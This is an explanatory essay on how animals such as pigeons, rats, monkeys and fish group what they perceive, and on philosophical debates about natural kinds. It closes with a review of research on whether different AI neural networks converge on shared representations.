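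After about 75 sessions, the researchers tested the birds with new slides. They estimated how often a picture with the target would draw faster pecking than one without it. A bird that couldn't tell them apart would score 50%. The averages were 85% for trees and 79% each for water and the woman, about the same as in training. At least three of the four pigeons trained on trees rejected a vine on a wall and celery, which suggests that they weren't just pecking at anything green.

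Pigeons have also learned to tell apart pictures of chairs, cars, flowers and people, and to pick out pictures of fish. But Weisman and Spetch (2010), in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects*, argue that researchers often assume, without checking, that pigeons see photographs as pictures of objects. They cite an experiment in which pigeons distinguished male from female human faces by surface texture rather than shape. In another, only one of six pigeons learned to tell ten slides of one pigeon from ten slides of another, although pigeons readily told live birds apart. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) also think pigeons probably reduce these problems to a few visual features. A pigeon could then separate chairs from cars by a mixture of colour, outline and texture, without connecting the pictures with real objects.

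### Pigeons reading medical images

Pigeons can learn to classify tissue samples as benign or malignant, even though pathologists base that distinction on what the cells are likely to do in the body, which can mean nothing to a pigeon. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) trained four birds to peck one button for benign breast tissue and another for malignant. Over 15 days, their accuracy rose from 50%, or chance, to 85%. The researchers then mixed in new slides, for which either answer earned food. The pigeons were right on 85% of the new slides and 87% of the familiar ones.

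The birds relied partly on colour and brightness. Four other pigeons, trained with slides that were all one hue and similar in brightness, learned those slides well but did worse on new ones than the first group had. The birds' mistakes also suggest that they had learned what malignant tissue usually looks like. The benign slide they found hardest was densely packed with cells, much like a sheet of cancer cells.

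The pigeons failed to learn to tell from an X-ray whether a breast lump was malignant, a task that is difficult even for radiologists. After 80 days of training, two of the four birds were right about 80% of the time. On the first day of testing, the four averaged 71% with familiar X-rays and exactly 50% with new ones. They had memorised the pictures, but judging by their training scores alone, at least two of them would have seemed able to recognise a malignant lump.

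### Rats and changing views

An object casts a different image on the eye whenever it turns or moves away. In 2009, Davide Zoccolan and his colleagues tested whether rats could recognise objects despite such changes. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* describes this as the first systematic study of the question. The rats learned to tell two objects apart from one standard view of each, then practised with some changes in the objects' appearance before being tested on many new changes. Each rat looked at the screen through a hole, which kept its distance constant so that the researchers could control how large the objects appeared. The rats still recognised the objects when their appearance had changed substantially.

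According to *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, rats come to recognise an object from new views through two processes. A rat recognises some new views immediately because they look enough like a view it knows, and it gradually learns the others one by one. The paper finds this consistent with much of the research on people, so rats and people may share this ability for similar reasons.

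However, a rat choosing between only two objects might need just one distinctive feature of each, as the dolphins might have needed with pipe shapes. Recognising one object in many views is also different from grouping different objects. The experiment doesn't show which of the two objects a rat would find more like a third, or whether a person would agree.

### Separating an object from its background

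To recognise an object, an animal must first separate it from its background. Motion is an especially reliable cue, because a moving object continually covers and uncovers parts of the background, whatever its texture. Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, tested which animals use this cue. The animals had to find a square on the left or right of a screen while the square and its background moved back and forth in opposite directions. In the easiest version, the square's stripes were at right angles to the background's. In the hardest, both had the same kind of irregular, natural-looking texture, so the square was hard to see unless it moved.

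Mice trained to touch the side with a square were right 88% of the time with crossed stripes after a week, but only about 71% of the time with natural textures after 13 days. Two macaques scored above 90% with both stripes and textures in their first session. The researchers then spent 26 sessions gradually changing the stripes into natural textures, and three of four mice learned to do the task with the textures. When these three saw new textures, their average dropped to 60%. With the old textures, they still scored 87% after the researchers stopped the motion, even though the square was then barely visible. They had apparently memorised which side to touch for each of the four training patterns. The macaques did much worse on the natural textures without motion, because they had been using the motion to find the square.

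Tree shrews, which are small non-primate mammals, also failed with new natural textures, but mouse lemurs, which are small primates, succeeded. The two species see equally fine detail, so eyesight doesn't explain the difference. Luongo and colleagues conclude that humans, macaques and mouse lemurs can all use opposing motion to separate an object from its background, while mice and tree shrews rely on texture.

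Common ancestry could explain why the three primates agree, but archerfish can also use motion to separate a figure from its background. In *Figure-ground segmentation based on motion in the archerfish*, Volotsky and Segev (2024) tested these fish, which shoot down insects with jets of water. The fish hit the moving square more often than chance even though every natural texture was new to them. When the square was still, five of seven fish performed near chance. The fish could see the experimenter, who might have given them unintended cues, but such cues should have helped with still squares as well. Archerfish are much more distantly related to primates than mice are, so either the ability evolved more than once or some mammals lost it. The local-tuning view would predict this ability in archerfish because it is useful for hunting by sight, but mice also use sight when they hunt.

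### Monkeys, people and similar mistakes

Two animals that both score 90% may fail on entirely different pictures, so their mistakes can reveal more than their correct answers. In 2015, Rishi Rajalingham and his colleagues gave macaques and people a matching task with images of three-dimensional objects and recorded which objects they confused. The two species' patterns of confusion were very similar. This is better evidence for a shared similarity space than a high score, because the monkeys weren't trained to make the same mistakes as people. However, the confusions showed no clear sign of broad categories such as living and non-living things.

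In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and his colleagues compared neural dissimilarity matrices, which record how differently the brain responds to each pair of pictures, from monkeys and people who had seen the same 92 pictures. The matrices were similar, and in both species the pictures of animate things, such as faces and bodies, formed a group separate from the inanimate ones.

That agreement could come from shape, because faces resemble other faces and most four-legged animals have similar outlines. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* concludes that shape similarity explains the responses in this part of the monkey brain better than category membership does. It adds that many categories researchers look for, especially among inanimate objects, are probably arbitrary collections to a monkey.

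One way to separate the two explanations is to change how the pictures look but not what they show. Morfoisse (2025) trained a computer program to identify categories from monkeys' brain responses to photographs, then tested it on responses to more abstract pictures of the same things. In two monkeys, this worked mostly for faces. In the one person analysed for comparison, brain activity mainly separated animate from inanimate things, however abstract the picture. One person and two monkeys are too few to establish a difference between the species, but the result suggests that they may differ even when their responses to photographs are similar.

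### Three monkeys and more than ten rules

*A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of which categories monkeys can learn. Three rhesus macaques completed about 315,000 trials on more than ten tasks, or 26 counting variations. In each trial, a picture appeared on a touchscreen with two grey boxes, and the monkey dragged the picture into one of the boxes. The picture then reappeared at the correct box, and the monkey got juice if it had chosen correctly. The monkeys had to work out the rule from this feedback.

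They first learned to tell animate from inanimate things in 96 grey pictures without backgrounds, and reached about 90% correct within four to six days. They then learned several other rules just as quickly, including natural versus artificial objects and mammals versus reptiles and amphibians.

Larger tests showed that the monkeys weren't just remembering pictures. The researchers trained them on 100 photographs for each of three rules, then showed them between about 1,600 and 3,600 new ones, once each. The monkeys were right 75–93% of the time. They did about as well with kinds of object that were missing from the training set as with kinds that were in it. For example, a monkey that had seen no photographs of spiders in training could still group a spider with the animals. The monkeys also coped with cartoons, silhouettes, colourless photographs and animals with distorted fur texture,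 so no single one of these cues can explain their success. *Animacy processing by distributed and interconnected networks in the temporal cortex* describes a separate experiment in which two Japanese macaques learned to separate living from non-living things in short films and were right on 83% and 67% of new clips.

Zhang's team also invented meaningless rules. In one, they assigned kinds of object to the two boxes at random, so that apples and horses might go in one box and bottles and deer in the other. The monkeys learned this rule more slowly than the ordinary ones and did worse with new pictures of the same kinds of object.

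Monkeys could separate indoor from outdoor scenes, and objects that are large in real life from small ones, but they had trouble with some rules that people find easy. They did poorly at separating things to do with fire, such as cigarettes and fire engines, from things to do with water, such as hoses and bathtubs. When separating objects from Eastern and Western cultures, such as chopsticks and violins, they reached 88% accuracy on the training set but did no better than guessing on new pictures. As with the pigeons and the X-rays, accuracy in training did not show that they had learned the rule.

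People were almost perfect on all the rules, but they were students and staff at a Chinese research institute who had learned about chopsticks and violins from daily life. The monkeys had grown up in a laboratory. Wang asks whether monkeys with richer experience could learn the cultural rule, which nobody has tested.

Even when monkeys and humans both sort pictures correctly, they may not be using the same rule. The researchers estimated how difficult each picture was from the speed and accuracy of the answers. Pictures that were harder for people tended to be harder for monkeys, but the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.43, so difficulty for one species accounted for 9–18% of the variation in difficulty for the other. The monkeys had trouble with a coiled snake and with a roast chicken, which counted as inanimate. They also failed with pictures scrambled so that only the texture of each small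 region remained, although people can still reliably tell animals from objects in such pictures. Two of the three monkeys later learned to sort the scrambled pictures, including new ones, but they hadn't carried the original rule over. A reviewer of the study thought it was still unclear whether monkeys and humans apply the same category rules. In reply, the researchers plan to check whether the pictures that monkeys consistently get wrong also slow people down.

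### Comparing monkeys and people with neural networks

Zhang and colleagues gave the same tasks to artificial neural networks. For every new picture, they calculated how often monkeys and people were right and how likely each network was to be right. They then measured the distance between these lists of scores. If monkeys were right 67% of the time on one picture and people 100%, that picture added 0.33² to the squared distance between the two species.

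Monkeys were closest to networks trained on images alone, such as AlexNet, while people were closest to CLIP and SigLIP2, which learned by matching images with text. The image-only networks did poorly on the fire and culture rules, but CLIP did better than chance on both. This suggests that such groupings are hard to learn from images alone and easier to learn from language.

The distance depends on overall scores as well as on which pictures were difficult, so people could be close to CLIP partly because both did well. But a measure based on correlations, which ignores overall scores, gave similar results. It is harder to tell whether language itself makes the difference, because CLIP and SigLIP2 are also large-scale models, and more varied training pictures might have helped them. Networks like AlexNet, though trained without sentences, also did not quite learn from "images alone", because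 people had sorted their training photographs into 1,000 categories.

### Where the agreement comes from

Monkeys and people inherited much of their visual system from the same ancestors, so their agreement may reflect primate vision more than the world. Pigeons are a better test because, according to Dittrich and Adam (2010), the visual systems of birds and mammals have developed independently since their last common ancestor, about 310 million years ago. But most of the evidence on pigeons concerns which answers they can learn to give. Nobody has tested pigeons on as many rules as Zhang's team used with monkeys, or compared their errors with people's as closely.

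Similar needs could explain some of the agreement. Almost any animal benefits from telling living things from objects, and both pigeons and people might need to find trees. But pigeons have never needed to recognise chairs, or tumours under a microscope. A defender of local tuning can reply that selection gave pigeons a flexible way of learning which sights go with food, and that the experimenters put it to a new use. That is plausible, but it means that selection gave pigeons a general ability to find groups rather than a similarity space suited only to their own tasks.

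A general ability can sort pictures into categories only if the pictures contain patterns that distinguish those categories. Zhang's team showed that they do. Simple measures of colour, brightness and texture were right only about 60% of the time on the three large sets of photographs, while the neural networks scored above 90%. The networks share no evolutionary history or survival needs with monkeys, so their success suggests that many categories correspond to complex visual patterns that very different learners can discover. This is good evidence for the shared-structure view, though it would be stronger if people hadn't taken the photographs and labelled the training pictures.

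People also chose the categories. There are more than 10²⁸ ways to divide 100 pictures into two equal groups, and researchers test the few that they have names for. An animal that learns one of these divisions can make it, but might never have done so without training. It might find it easier to learn other divisions that no researcher has thought to test.

The random groupings in Zhang's experiment only partly answer this worry. Monkeys found human categories easier than random ones, but almost any learner should find a random grouping hard. A fairer test would compare human categories with groupings that come naturally to another animal, such as pictures a pigeon confuses before it has been trained to sort them. If people and monkeys also found those groupings easy to learn, it would be much harder to argue that the agreement comes from the experimenters' choice of categories.

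## Whether species differences count against kinds in nature

Species differ in what they treat as alike, but this alone doesn't show whether nature has kinds of its own. The table compares the main cases and lists in its last column which of four explanations fits each best: the animals' tasks, their ancestry, the physics of their senses and surroundings, or signals that evolved to suit the receiver.

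| Case | What differs | What agrees | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees and people looking at flowers | Two petals that look white to people can differ in ultraviolet; bees miss differences at the red end | Not compared directly | Ancestry for the receptors; signal evolution for their fit with flowers |
| Hummingbirds and people | Hummingbirds can tell ultraviolet+red from red | Not compared directly | Ancestry |
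| Capuchins with two or three cone types | Success with conspicuous fruit and camouflaged insects | Which conspicuous fruits they eat after investigating | None of the four: chance gives each monkey its cones |
| Blue and red cichlids | Tuning of the long-wavelength cone | Not compared directly | Physics of the water, acting through selection |
| Mantis shrimp and other animals | Coarse discrimination despite 12 receptor types | Some comparison between receptors | Unclear |
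| Zebra and Bengalese finches | Only zebra finches showed an orange–red boundary | Probably their receptors | Task or upbringing |
| Macaques and people seeing colours | People share colour categories; the macaques showed none in common | Order of hues around the colour circle | Ancestry for the order; perhaps language for the categories |
| Bats and people | Sponge walls and glass | Ordinary solid obstacles | Physics and learning |
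| Elephantnose fish and people | The fish may take a capacitor for a larva | Fish, water plants and insect larvae differ both electrically and by sight | Physics; perhaps task for the preferred larva |
| Fruit fly species | Noni attracts one species and repels others | Each responds to both noni acids in the same way | Task |
| Mosquitoes, mice and people smelling | Receptors, and what an odour means to the animal | A map built from human descriptions helps predict all their responses | Shared chemistry or shared needs |
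| Monkeys and people sorting pictures | Which pictures are hard; groups that depend on culture | Many categories, including animate and inanimate | Ancestry and patterns in the pictures |

Task is clearly the best explanation only for the fruit flies. Species mostly agree on broad groups and disagree on fine distinctions or on what a stimulus means to the animal. The shared-structure view predicts this pattern, but the pattern would probably appear to some extent even if that view were wrong, because two observers can agree on a broad division more easily than on a full ranking. Several comparisons are also missing, because biologists have usually tested what a species can tell apart rather than which of two things it finds more similar to a third.

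### An argument from disagreement

Call a kind universal if it is the same for every species. The case against universal kinds might go like this:

1. Similarity spaces differ between species.
2. The differences follow the species' tasks.
3. If selection had tuned similarity to universal kinds, the spaces would agree.
4. So selection does not tune similarity to universal kinds.

The conclusion follows from (1) and (3) alone. The claim about tasks is meant to rule out another explanation, that selection pushes every species towards the same kinds but does so imperfectly. Species could then differ because each falls short in its own way. But if the similarities each species perceives are exactly the ones its tasks require, it is more likely that selection pushed them towards different kinds.

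Similarity spaces clearly differ between species. Two lights that look identical to a person can look different to a hummingbird, so the distance between them is zero in the person's space but not in the hummingbird's. This doesn't show that the two species would divide a meadow or a forest into different groups of things.

The differences follow tasks in some cases but not in others. A difference can be useful to an animal without having evolved for that use. Hummingbirds can use ultraviolet to find sugar, but vertebrates had four cone types long before there were hummingbirds. Bees' receptors are older than flowers. Physics also limits what a sense can do, whatever the animal needs. Echoes carry no colour information, so a bat can't use them to tell red paint from blue.

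The best evidence for (2) comes from the fruit fly that lives on noni, because swapping one of its receptor genes weakened its attraction to the fruit. But the receptor's tuning probably changed before the fly evolved its taste for noni. An opponent of universal kinds doesn't need every difference between species to follow a task, but a few good examples would support only the weaker conclusion that selection sometimes tunes perceived similarity to something other than kinds in nature.

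### Two observers and eight objects

The claim that tuning to universal kinds would produce agreement is the weakest step, because it doesn't specify what the species would agree about.

In a hypothetical example, two numbers describe each object: its size and the strength of its smell. One group has four objects at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and a second group has the same layout shifted by (10,10). One animal senses only size and another senses only smell.

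The animal that senses size perceives the object at (0,0) as identical to the one at (0,1) and different from the one at (1,0), while the animal that senses smell perceives the reverse. The same goes for all eight objects, so the two animals never agree about an object's nearest neighbour. But both animals find the same two groups, because for each animal, objects in the same group differ by at most 1 and objects in different groups differ by at least 9.

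A researcher could therefore report almost any degree of agreement between these animals, depending on which pairs of objects they compared. The correlation between the animals' distances is 0.98 across all 28 pairs, but −0.5 across the 12 pairs within groups.

Even if selection had tuned both animals perfectly to the two groups, they could still disagree about every nearest neighbour. So (3) is false if it means that the animals would agree about all distances. It is more plausible if it means that they would agree about the main groups, but then (1) must mean that species disagree about the main groups, and the table contains little evidence of that.

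The example assumes that size and smell vary together. If the second group were shifted by (10,0) instead, the animal that senses size would still find both groups, but the animal that senses smell could not. It would register four 0s and four 1s, with half of each group in each set. A sponge wall causes a similar problem for bats, because its width and the loudness of its echo aren't related in the usual way.

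So the question is partly whether the properties that different species sense occur together in the world. Researchers can often find this out without testing any animals. For example, they can measure whether things that look like insect larvae also share electrical properties.

It also doesn't follow from (4) that nature has no universal kinds. Many consider the chemical elements the paradigm examples of natural kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. No animal's eyes sort metals by atomic number, but that is no reason to doubt that gold and copper are different elements. A conclusion about nature would require the further premise that animals would have benefited from sensing its kinds and could have evolved to do so. That is plausible for poisons and predators but not for most of chemistry.

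### Quine on colour

Species differ most clearly in which colours they perceive as similar, but Quine thought colour had little to do with nature's real divisions. Khalidi quotes his remark that colour is "king in our innate quality space" but "undistinguished in cosmic circles". According to *Simple Colours* (2009), most philosophers would agree with at least the second half of that remark.

Quine expected each science to replace our innate sense of similarity with its own measure. Chemists would compare molecules by composition, and biologists would compare organisms by ancestry or genes. If he was right, the fact that bees and people group colours differently doesn't count against kinds in nature, because colours are not natural kinds.

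This fits awkwardly with his appeal to natural selection. If selection favours a sense of similarity that fits the regularities of nature, it seems odd that this sense gives so much weight to colour, which matters so little in physics. A natural reply is that colour is a good guide to whether a fruit is ripe, even if it is a poor guide to what the universe is made of. But only some animals need to find ripe fruit, so anyone who replies this way grants much of the local-tuning view.

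Quine's explanation would be in doubt if animals with very different similarity spaces were equally good at predicting what mattered to them. Capuchins provide slight evidence of this, because trichromatic females showed no reproductive advantage. However, the two types of monkey may compensate for their differences in other ways, such as by sniffing fruit.

### Can a bee and a person both be right about a petal?

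Allen (2009), in *Inter-species variation in colour perception*, examines an argument that objects have no colours. An object appears one colour to one species and another colour to a different species. According to the argument, it can't be both colours, and there is no good reason to side with either species, so it is neither.

Allen argues that a leaf can have both the colour a person sees and the colour a pigeon sees, because the two belong to different ranges of properties. Shape and weight are also different kinds of property, which is why a box can be both square and heavy, even though nothing can be both round and square. A leaf may not appear green to a pigeon, but that doesn't mean it appears *not* to be green.

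On this account, both animals in the eight-object example are right, one about size and the other about smell. The account would be harder to defend for two species whose colour spaces had the same dimensions but put the same surfaces in different places. Those species would disagree about the same property, and at least one would have to be wrong.

Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, argue that colours are physical properties of objects. They identify each colour with a type of reflectance, where reflectance is the proportion of light a surface reflects at each wavelength. They use types because surfaces with very different reflectances, called metamers, can look exactly the same shade of red. Byrne and Hilbert accept that these types are of no interest to physicists, but the types are still real, since rubies would have had the same type of reflectance if people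 had never evolved. Because one surface belongs to many types at once, a bee and a person can respond to different types without either being mistaken.

Thompson, Palacios and Varela (1992) argue in *Ways of coloring* that comparing species shows the need for an account of colour based on both the animal's experience and its ecology. They reject both the view that colour is in the object and the view that it is in the head. In their view, vision guides an animal's activity in an environment that this activity largely determines, so vision can't simply recover features that were already there.

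Thompson later illustrated this with the possibility that primates' colour vision and the colours of fruit evolved together. Byrne and Hilbert reply with an analogy. Suppose a car company designs its cup holders to fit a coffee company's cups, the coffee company then adjusts its cups to fit the holders better, and so on. The two shapes evolve together, but shape is still a physical property. Likewise, bees' eyes help to explain why petals have the colours they do, but a petal's reflectance is still a measurable physical property.

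Similarity is a harder problem for Byrne and Hilbert. Purple looks more like blue than like green, but nothing obvious in the reflectances of purple, blue and green objects explains why. Thompson and his co-authors, among others, have raised this objection.

Byrne and Hilbert answer that vision represents surfaces as having proportions of four basic hues: red, yellow, green and blue. A purple surface might be 55% red and 45% blue, so it shares a component with blue but not with green. They connect these proportions with the visual system's comparisons between cones, such as subtracting the M cones' response from the L cones' response.

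If this is right, colours can be physical while the similarities between them depend on the species. A bee has different receptors from a human and makes different comparisons, so it would presumably group reflectances differently. Someone can therefore agree with Byrne and Hilbert that tomatoes really are red and still deny that colour similarity marks a universal kind.

Experiments could count against either side. Byrne and Hilbert identify colour with reflectance partly because people and many other animals see an object's colour as roughly constant when the light changes. If this constancy turned out to be rare, reflectance would be much less likely to be what colour vision detects. The view of Thompson and his co-authors would be weakened if animals with the same receptors always arranged colours in the same way, however differently they lived. The evidence from zebra and Bengalese finches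 gives their view some support.

### Akins on senses that serve the animal

The philosopher Kathleen Akins criticised the assumption that animals' senses take neutral measurements in *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states* (1996). She argued that some senses are "narcissistic", meaning that their signals reflect the animal's own interests rather than describing the world objectively.

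Skin, for example, is a poor thermometer. If a person holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both in tepid water, the tepid water feels colder to the hand that was in the warm water. Teaching slides from UC San Diego list other problems. The signal from a patch of skin depends on how many receptors it contains, and a receptor can respond equally to two different temperatures, one above and one below the temperature that excites it most.

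But the skin may be signaling its own gain or loss of heat rather than the temperature of the water. In the tepid water, one hand is losing heat and the other is gaining it. The water therefore feels cool to the first and warm to the second, and both sensations correctly reflect what is happening to the skin.

In *More Than Mere Coloring*, Akins (2001) similarly suspects that human colour vision serves mainly to detect contrasts between wavelengths, which help people pick out objects, rather than to show them what colour things are. She discusses M.S., a man with brain damage who said the world looked grey and who scored no better than chance on a standard colour test. He could still trace a green cross on a checkerboard whose squares varied in brightness.

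If the function of a sense isn't to sort things by colour or temperature, differences between species in how it responds to colour or temperature are poor evidence about whether those properties form kinds. This weakens both the argument from disagreement and any argument that treats agreement between species as neutral evidence about the world.

However, a sense can serve an animal's needs only if its signals depend reliably on something. The flow of heat into the skin is as much a physical fact as the temperature of the water. An animal's needs may determine which physical facts it detects, but those facts are no less real for that reason.

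Honeybees use brightness when flying towards light but not when choosing coloured discs for food, which is closer to what Akins would expect. Her view would be less convincing if animals measured properties equally well whether or not they had any use for them.

### Dupré's overlapping kinds

John Dupré accepts that kinds are real but denies that there is only one correct set of them, a view he calls promiscuous realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with lilies. People call callas and cannas lilies, but botanists put neither in the lily genus. Dupré regards both classifications as legitimate, depending on one's interests.

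Suppose we add two more groups of objects, so that there are groups at (0,0), (10,0), (0,10) and (10,10), with size on one axis and strength of smell on the other. The animal that senses size separates small objects from large ones, and the animal that senses smell separates faint ones from strong ones. Their categories cut across each other, but each follows a real gap between groups. Some philosophers hold that when two natural kinds overlap, one must contain the other, which would mean that the two animals' categories can't all be natural kinds. Dupré rejects this requirement.

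On his view, species could disagree even about the main groups and all be right. But if there are countless real kinds, almost any grouping might be one, in which case no experiment could provide evidence against the theory.

Magnus (2012) offers a stricter standard in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*. He agrees that the world has too many real divisions for any one enquiry to follow. A scientist can describe a pig in terms of its molecules, its cells or its metabolic systems, and none of these descriptions is more natural than the others. But he counts a category as a natural kind for a domain only if science in that domain can't succeed without it.

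For animals, this suggests asking which categories a species needs to predict what matters to it. Promiscuous realism would look less attractive if species with very different needs kept forming the same groups, even when other groups would have served them just as well. It would gain support if these species succeeded with categories that cut across one another.

### Boyd and the causes behind a kind

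Richard Boyd's account explains why different properties might go together. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), he argues that categories support reliable predictions only if they fit the causal structure of the world. Geneticists can't define "gene" however they like, because they use the category to explain and predict. Since little besides table manners depends on what counts as a "fish fork", its definition is more or less a matter of choice.

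Boyd holds that many kinds are clusters of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Biological species are his main example. Interbreeding helps keep members of a species similar, but not every member has every property, and some populations fall between two species. A kind can therefore be real even if its boundaries are not sharp.

In the example of the eight objects, such a mechanism would explain why the larger objects also smell stronger. The tick relies on a similar connection. Butyric acid, warmth and blood occur together because of how mammals' bodies work, so a tick that detects the first two can find the third. The tick's category suits its task because it matches this causal connection.

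The most serious difficulty for the argument from disagreement is that it treats tuning to tasks and tuning to kinds as alternatives. An animal usually needs to make reliable predictions to succeed at its tasks, so selection for success can produce a fit with some part of the world's causal structure. Different tasks may involve different parts of that structure, so species needn't agree about everything.

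Boyd was writing about scientific categories, and animals can often manage with less accurate ones. A bird that avoids anything with yellow and black stripes will miss some harmless meals, but it may live longer than one that stops to identify each insect. Selection favours the rule that most improves survival and reproduction overall, which may not be the one that follows nature's divisions most closely.

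If a species kept making successful predictions about new cases with a category that matched no underlying mechanism, that would count against extending Boyd's account to animals. Success with familiar cases wouldn't be enough, because an animal can memorise those, as the pigeons did with X-rays of breast lumps.

### What agreement between species adds

The biologist Ernst Mayr took it as evidence that species are real that people living in the mountains of New Guinea recognised the same species as Western scientists did. In *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, Slater and Borghini cite Alexander Rosenberg's objection that such agreement might reflect a way of seeing that all humans share.

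Some animals can help answer Rosenberg more than others. Macaques' agreement with people could reflect a way of seeing that primates share. Agreement between a person using sight and an elephantnose fish using its electric sense would be much harder to explain that way. The fish's electric signals could separate some of the groups that people see, but nobody has yet given the fish a large and varied set of objects to sort and compared its groups with a person's.

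## What animal senses suggest about AI representations

Comparing how two systems group a large, varied set of objects is much easier with artificial neural networks than with fish. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called its representation of that item. The distances between these lists define a similarity space, and representational alignment is the degree to which two systems arrange the same items in the same way. Networks that learned from different data are often partly aligned. This could be because they learned the same structure in the world, but the animal cases suggest several other ways agreement can arise.

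### Two hypotheses about convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the world outside. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event. Part of the argument is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that can do more tasks should differ less. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also aligned better with vision networks, although the language models had learned only from text.

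John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis is about concepts rather than distances. According to it, a few summary facts about most physical systems are enough to predict their effects on distant things, and many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of this work, separates the claim that minds converge from a particular mathematical account of what they converge on.

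Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a later version of the mathematics. A natural latent is a variable that you can work out from any one part of a system and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. For example, you can work out the temperature of a gas from any large portion of it, and once you know the temperature, measuring one portion tells you nothing more about another. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the same observations, and each uses its own hidden variables to explain how those observations are related. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's variable is a natural latent, you can work it out from the other agent's variables.

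Natural abstractions could exist even if the Platonic hypothesis were false. In the earlier example of eight objects, the group an object belongs to is a natural latent, because either size or smell alone reveals it, and size and smell are unrelated within each group. Yet the two animals disagree about every nearest neighbour. The theorem applies only to observations that both agents make predictions about. A hummingbird sees ultraviolet light and a person does not, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the person can work out a concept that depends on ultraviolet.

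### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured alignment with a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, they found the k items closest to it in each network and counted how many were on both lists:

score = number of neighbours in common / k

Huh and colleagues scored each item by the fraction of its k nearest neighbours that two networks share, then averaged the scores over all the items. Suppose k is 3, and the pictures closest to a photograph of a robin in a vision network show a sparrow, a finch and a red apple. In a language model, the captions closest to the robin's caption describe the sparrow, the finch and a Christmas card. The networks share two neighbours out of three, so the robin's score is 0.67. With 1,024 items and a k of 10, unrelated networks would score about 0.01. The highest score they report between vision and language is 0.16. They leave open whether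 this is strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with most of the differences still to explain.

The choice of k can determine the result. In the example with two animals and eight objects, the score is 0 when k is 1 and rises to 1 when k is 3, because each object's three nearest neighbours are then the rest of its group for both animals.

### The tests of 2026

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept k at 10 in *Back into Plato's Cave* but drew the neighbours from far more items. The score between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small set, a photograph of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both networks because the set contains no closer match. In a large set, its nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision network, but a caption about the same model of car for the language model.

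As the sets grew, pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models stayed much more closely aligned than pairs that mixed the two, so a larger set doesn't eliminate all agreement. The score between vision and language also held steady when k was kept at 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but not fine detail.

Some of their other results don't divide so neatly. They compared the networks' full rankings of distances between pictures from 1,000 categories. Agreement between vision and language was only 51–58% as strong as agreement between vision networks. But it was 77–85% as strong within categories, and about 84% as strong when they compared only the average positions of the categories. By this measure, the networks agreed about as well on detail as on categories. (The comparison is rough, because the reference pairs of vision networks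 may not be the same.)

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which a network's size can inflate alignment scores. Larger networks describe each item with more numbers, which raises some scores even between unrelated networks. They also tend to have more layers, or stages of processing, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, which gives more chances for a high score.

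To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the best match many times. They then took a threshold that such mismatched data would exceed no more than 5% of the time and treated it as the new zero:

corrected score = (original score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

An original score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. Scores below the threshold become 0.

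Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. For a common global measure, which compares the networks' whole tables of similarities, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. More able language models matched the vision networks more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

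But their local measure ignores distances and their global one doesn't, so the contrast may have little to do with local and global. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tested a global measure that ignores distances. The measure joins all the items in each network's space with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two networks have in common. This count still rose with the networks' ability after the correction.

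You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link when the corresponding distances differed between the two networks. At one setting, a 5% difference in distance reduced the credit to about 61%. The average local score fell to 39% of its earlier value and the global score to 35%. They conclude that, at both scales, networks converge much more on which items are related than on the distances between them.

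These results conflict less than they seem to. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set, and 1% of 15 million is 150,000. The local agreement that Gröger and colleagues report is therefore much the same as what Koepke and colleagues call coarse agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the studies reached different conclusions because they set different standards for agreement. It attributes at least part of the fall in Koepke's scores to the fixed k, because the k nearest neighbours lie closer and closer as a set grows.

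They also weaken the spanning-tree evidence for global agreement. The tree always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the networks shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with a k of 1.

The main dispute is over whether distances across the whole representation space converge. Shi and colleagues show that when a score comes from the best match across many layers, correcting it can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and global alignment from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right.

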